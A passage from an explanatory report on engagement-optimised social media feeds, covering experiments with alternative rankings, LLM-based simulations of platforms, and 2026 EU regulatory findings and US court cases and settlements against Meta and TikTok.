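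The alternative rankings reduced time spent by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two. The study's subtitle claim of less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement" is accurate for X but somewhat overstated for Facebook and Reddit. A company deciding whether to adopt one of these rankings would also want to know its effect on retention, for which minutes of use are only a rough guide.

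Although users became a little less hostile, they also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and challenges to people's preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that the added posts may have displaced posts they valued.

The sample limits how far the results apply. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension worked only on computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so the full effect of these rankings could be larger.

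*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the small change in polarisation still matters, partly because it compares well with the results of similar experiments. One of these, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 users for ten days, and did not significantly affect how often they reposted or liked posts. A platform could also apply a new ranking to everyone indefinitely, which might lead creators to write less hostile posts.

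### Do simulated fixes work any better?

Researchers can use simulations to study effects on whole networks. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 users simulated by a language model, each with a profile based on a real American survey respondent. These users wrote posts, reposted others and chose whom to follow. Three familiar problems emerged: users mostly followed others who shared their politics, a few accounts got most of the attention, and strong partisans had slightly more influence than moderates.

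The researchers then tried six fixes, in more extreme forms than a company would be likely to adopt:

- A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly. On a scale where 0 means equal followings and 1 means one account has every follower, inequality fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But strong partisans gained relative influence.
- Favouring posts with bridging traits weakened the advantage of strong partisans and slightly increased links between the parties. However, attention became more concentrated on a few high-scoring posts.
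- Showing fewer widely reposted posts reduced inequality, but less than the chronological feed did.
- Showing more posts from the other party changed little, because users kept engaging with their own side.
- Hiding follower and repost counts, or hiding users' biographies, also had little effect on the three problems.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from how people repost and follow, rather than from ranking algorithms. The design of their simulation only partly supports this, because half of each simulated user's timeline was popular posts from strangers, a simple form of engagement ranking. Still, users kept to their own side even when the researchers made that half chronological. The simulation did not model user satisfaction, so it can't predict whether people would stay on a platform that adopted any of these fixes.

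*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to get people to engage with news by showing 13,835 simulated X users feeds of 40 posts. In an ordinary feed, about 1% of their likes, comments, reposts and follows involved verified news. Adding two news posts at random positions raised this to 8%, and adding four raised it to 12%. Placing two near the top raised it to 41%.

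The position of news in a feed may well affect real people too, but probably less than it affected the simulated users. Each simulated user read the whole feed at once, and the researchers left out those who never reacted to anything. They checked the effect of adding news against a study of real people, but not the much larger effect of moving news up the feed.

### Public broadcasters and the duty to offer variety

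German law requires public broadcasters to offer a broad, neutral and objective selection of information. In *Democratic Algorithms*, the sociologist Poechhacker (2024) describes joining a team that was building a video service for one of these broadcasters in 2016 and 2017. Recommender systems typically suggest programmes similar to those a viewer has already watched, but the broadcaster had to offer variety. Editors had traditionally provided it through the broadcast schedule, which on-demand viewers don't follow.

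The team's task was harder because "diversity" has several meanings. Content diversity concerns what the service offers, and exposure diversity concerns what people watch. If the service recommends a documentary about farm subsidies to everyone and nobody plays it, it has provided only content diversity. Poechhacker describes pursuing content diversity as enabling citizens to be informed, and pursuing exposure diversity as trying to produce informed citizens. The second approach is closer to civic formation but more paternalistic, since the broadcaster would have to keep steering viewers towards programmes they had passed over.

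The choice also depends on one's theory of democracy, as in Helberger's comparison. Poechhacker also considers the view that democracy needs open conflict. After a programme about wind farms, a system based on this view would look for the position that differs most clearly from the one just shown, while a deliberative system might explain the arguments on each side.

Poechhacker studied how the team built the system, not its effects on viewers, so the study can't show whether variety reduces viewing time or retention. A public broadcaster, unlike an advertising-funded platform, has a legal reason to accept some loss of either. But Poechhacker warns that recommender systems can put media organisations under pressure to produce popular content.

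### Who chooses the new objective?

Someone has to decide what replaces engagement, even when the method seems to leave the decision to users. A company that ranks posts using survey answers, for example, still chooses the questions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

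Bridging requires someone to decide which groups need to agree. A score based on agreement between Republicans and Democrats would miss a dispute between landlords and tenants that cuts across both parties. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, academic judges assessed the entries and the research team made the final selection. Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the experiment and supplied the software behind two of the five rankings.

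Value sliders give users more say, but researchers still chose the 19 values. A user could also turn tolerance down to −1. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far people can suppress a value, but someone has to set that limit. The paper also acknowledges that platforms or governments could use the same method to force values on people.

Few of these objectives amount to civic formation. Demoting clickbait, misinformation and insults removes some content that might make people worse citizens, but it doesn't give them practice in citizenship. Add News came closer, since its designers meant it to increase knowledge of current events. It didn't do so, perhaps because the quiz covered only five prominent headlines at a time, which people could have heard about elsewhere during an election. In the French and German experiment, people who followed news accounts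 did learn more.

A platform that wanted to encourage a civic habit would have to reward the habit itself. It could rank posts higher when users open an article before sharing it, or read a reply from the other side to the end. Publishers would soon learn to design posts that prompt those actions too, so the platform would need to check whether people were reading more carefully or just clicking more.

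## What do courts and regulators now demand of engagement-optimised feeds?

European regulators want TikTok and Meta to make their feeds depend less on engagement, but have so far issued only preliminary findings. In the United States, the main cases have led to large payments and new limits on teenagers' accounts but have left Meta's ranking formula in place. Almost all of these cases concern minors, compulsive use or misleading statements. The EU's Digital Services Act also covers harm to civic discourse, but the European Commission's three 2026 findings on feeds are about health.

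### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under Article 27 of the Act, all but the smallest platforms that use a recommender system must explain its main parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. They must also tell users about any options for changing these parameters. The article doesn't expressly require platforms to disclose numerical weights, so a platform might say that it ranks posts by predicted replies without revealing whether a reply counts for more than a like.

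Article 34 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create, including risks to civic discourse, elections, public health and minors. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects each risk. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, which can include changing how they rank content.

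Article 38 requires these large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Katarzyna Szymielewicz, in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, argues that this has achieved little. The alternatives usually sort posts by time or popularity, platforms don't make them the default, and many people who try one soon switch back. *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who advises Meta, tried Facebook's chronological feed and soon switched back. He found it boring and thought the ranked feed benefited him in some ways. Like the platforms' own retention tests, he compared engagement ranking only with sorting by time, not with a better alternative.

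### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system could harm users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission wanted changes that included disabling infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

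The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram in July. According to its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night, users could easily dismiss its time-management tools, and its parental controls worked only for parents with enough time and technical skill. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The announcement doesn't specify how much less, or which signals should replace engagement. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis is contestable and that the decision is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

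The November finding against TikTok deals most directly with how a feed ranks videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who shows interest in videos about, say, sadness or body image is shown more and more of them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports officials as saying this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Seeing hundreds of "what I eat in a day" videos in a row may be harmful even if a single one is harmless.

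TikTok had already identified this risk in its 2025 risk assessment, which *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines. The company rated harm from "online engagement" as likely and its severity as medium-high, and rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium. It supports that last rating partly with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules. Those figures can't show whether its main safeguard against rabbit holes works, because that safeguard is software that spaces out similar videos which the rules allow. The Commission concluded that the software doesn't work, and that pressing "not interested" stops having an effect after a while.

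The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as viewing time. This would help users who linger on videos they wish they hadn't seen. But it could reduce people's exposure to opposing views, as the feed built from users' answers did in the 2023 Twitter audit. TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

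All three findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. A final decision against a company could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be nearly $15 billion at the rate it earned revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which, Martin reports, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. No real platform ranks by engagement alone, so a company that already demotes junk news and asks a few survey questions might argue that it complies.

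### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a young user, and awarded $6 million. Meta alone took in that much about every 13 minutes in the second quarter, so the verdict matters more for its legal theory than for the money. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) explains that Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers sued over the design of the apps. The judge agreed that Section 230 didn't cover such claims.

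In the first stage of New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury considered whether the company had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. It found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In the second stage, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court decided that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community that a court can order someone to remedy. The court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* of 6 August 2026 requires Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment.

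The judge accepted much of the state's account of the feed, finding that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and notifications made the apps "irresistibly compelling" for many adolescents, and that algorithmic recommendations could create harmful feedback loops. But the order grants no relief concerning "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", and it does not restrict autoplay or infinite scroll.

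Biedscheid gave several reasons. The state's proposals for the algorithm were too vague to measure, and carrying them out would be like putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution. Changing how the feed presents posts would also risk violating Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Because Meta was the only company in court, restricting common industry features could send its users to competitors without making them any safer. The judge thought lawmakers should regulate such features across the industry.

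The order does restrict one kind of recommendation, barring Meta from recommending a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to that minor. The judge considered algorithmic introductions between adults and adolescents the most significant source of sexual exploitation on the platforms. So a court can restrict a recommender system when the state identifies a specific harmful output, even if the court won't supervise the whole ranking. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* (2026) reports that Meta disagrees with the ruling and will appeal.

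### The settlement that ended the August trial

A larger case opened in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey sought to prove that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young users. Sataua reports that Meta put its theoretical exposure at $1.4 trillion. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the parties settled eight days after the case opened, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The judge approved the $17.1 billion deal with 29 states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The California Attorney General had announced the deal on behalf of a coalition of 51 attorneys general.

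The settlement does more to the feed than the New Mexico order does. The table compares their main rules for users under 18.

| | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day by default |
| Overnight access | No block | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. by default |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | No change | Teenagers can turn it off |
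| Ranking of posts | No change | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed |
| Outside supervision | Reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor |

The Daily Journal reports that parents can override the settlement's time limits, and that the overnight block will lengthen to nine hours after five years. Parents can also make the chronological feed their child's default, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. Otherwise the engagement-ranked feed stays in place until the teenager changes it. The Massachusetts Attorney General says Meta must show prompts with clear options for changing the feed. These should help, but most people keep the default, as Meta's test of hiding like counts showed.

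The auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", as quoted in OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), and can communicate directly with the attorneys general. This could show how much teenagers use the new options and whether the options reduce compulsive use. Meta has four to six months to introduce the teenage protections, so at the start of December 2026 it's too early to judge their effects.

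About 30% of the money, or roughly $5 billion, depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments. The AEI, an American think tank, points out that this would reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage. The condition also partly addresses the New Mexico judge's concern about regulating one company at a time, although neither competitor was a party to the case.

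### State laws on addictive feeds

California's legislature had already tried to regulate the whole industry in 2024 with the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which forbids companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The definition covers feeds that select or order posts using information about the user, with some exceptions. A feed based on a child's past clicks would count, but a list of new posts from accounts the child follows would not. New York passed a similar law the same year.

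NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law on free-speech grounds. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to block the rule on feeds. The judges reasoned that whether a feed expresses a company's own views depends on how that feed works, so the association couldn't settle the question for all its members at once. Meta's *Complaint* (2025), filed in its own name that November against California's attorney general, asks a federal court for a declaration and an injunction.

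The Ninth Circuit blocked the California rule that hid like counts from minors by default, because it restricted a particular kind of content. Biedscheid, by contrast, thought like counts were among the features least connected to content and ordered Meta to hide them. The two cases were different kinds of legal action, but the courts' reasoning shows how unsettled the boundary between content and design is.

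### Is ranking a form of speech?

In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick argues that there is no such boundary. He says nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that kept its scrolling, autoplay and recommendations but showed only videos of paint drying, so the harm must come from the content, which platforms aren't liable for under Section 230. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who considers decisions about how to present other people's posts to be editorial, like a newspaper editor's choice of what goes on the front page. Masnick warns that if courts can treat those decisions as defective products, small forums and search engines will be vulnerable too, since they also have to put something first.

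The New Mexico Department of Justice replies that it sued over Meta's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, not over Meta's role as a publisher. The paint example shows that design needs content to do harm, but it doesn't refute the department's argument, because design can still make the harm worse. A barman who refills every whisky glass without asking is partly responsible for how much people drink, even though nobody would get drunk if he served only water. Researchers can separate the effects of design and content by keeping the content the same and changing the design. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, people used the same apps less when they could set time limits.

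Even if a feed's design is shown to cause harm, however, regulating it can violate free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. But the majority didn't decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds solely to users' behaviour, giving them what they seem to want. Such a feed looks less like a newspaper's front page, since nobody at the company has decided that its top post deserves attention.

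Real feeds fall between the two. X's main model learns from users' behaviour, but its engineers also limit how many posts by one author appear near the top. If courts protect only feeds that apply a company's own standards, platforms that rank posts by quality or civic value will have a stronger free-speech defence than those that simply maximise clicks. Courts might then uphold a law against behavioural ranking, but would probably apply a stricter test to a law requiring a company to promote civil debate.

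This helps explain why the American cases rely on narrow legal theories. A time limit or a rule about notifications applies regardless of what the posts say. Disclosure requirements affect the ranking even less, because a company can keep an engagement-optimised feed as long as it describes the risks honestly. Courts also allow more protection for children than for adults. None of these theories would help an adult who enjoys the feed, understands how it works, and has stopped following what the town council does.

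### How could a regulator test for harm to civic discourse?

The Digital Services Act could cover that case in principle, because the risks in Article 34 aren't limited to minors or to people who regret their use. The Commission has applied this part of the law cautiously. Szymielewicz describes one exception, an investigation into TikTok after Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, had become the front-runner with the help of a huge TikTok campaign. Investigators are examining whether TikTok managed the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would manipulate its recommender system. It would be harder to show that ordinary engagement ranking harms civic discourse when nobody is manipulating it.

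A regulator would first have to choose what counts as harm, which depends on its theory of democracy. If it enforced one theory, it would come close to supervising political speech. It would be safer to start with harms that most theories recognise, such as people learning less about what they are voting on, or becoming more likely to repeat claims they haven't checked.

Regulators could then measure what the ranking shows people. In the November case, officials analysed about 20,000 videos and internal company documents, and told reporters they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. For civic discourse, regulators could run test accounts and compare the ranked feed with the unprofiled feed that Article 38 requires. If unsupported claims about an election made up 12 of every 100 posts in the ranked feed and 8 of every 100 in the unprofiled feed, the ranking would be amplifying those claims by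 half. The test would need many accounts and repeated rounds, because the results of the Finnish audit of Instagram changed greatly between rounds.

Measuring exposure can't show whether people become worse informed or change their habits. For that, a platform would have to assign rankings at random and survey users over time. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

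**people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²**

A study would need roughly 18,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about the smallest that the 2020 Meta experiment could detect. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) puts the number of Europeans who use TikTok at 170 million, so two such groups would make up about 0.02% of them. It would be easy to find enough users but harder to persuade them to keep answering surveys for a year.

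Platforms already run experiments of this kind for their own purposes. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. A sixteen-year-old who took his own life in 2022 was in that group. Regulators therefore shouldn't ask companies to withhold a safeguard when there is good reason to think it protects people, but they could ask for the results of past tests and require new ones that compare two acceptable rankings.

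The Act requires independent audits under Article 37 and gives approved researchers access to platform data under Article 40. Szymielewicz considers both mechanisms too new to evaluate the design of recommender systems properly. Better access to data would let outsiders check whether a remedy works. Isola argues that regulators should judge safeguards against rabbit holes by how much harmful repetition they prevent, and the same standard could apply to civic habits. If a platform prompts people to open an article before sharing it, it should report whether they read more articles, because the number of prompts displayed doesn't measure their habits.
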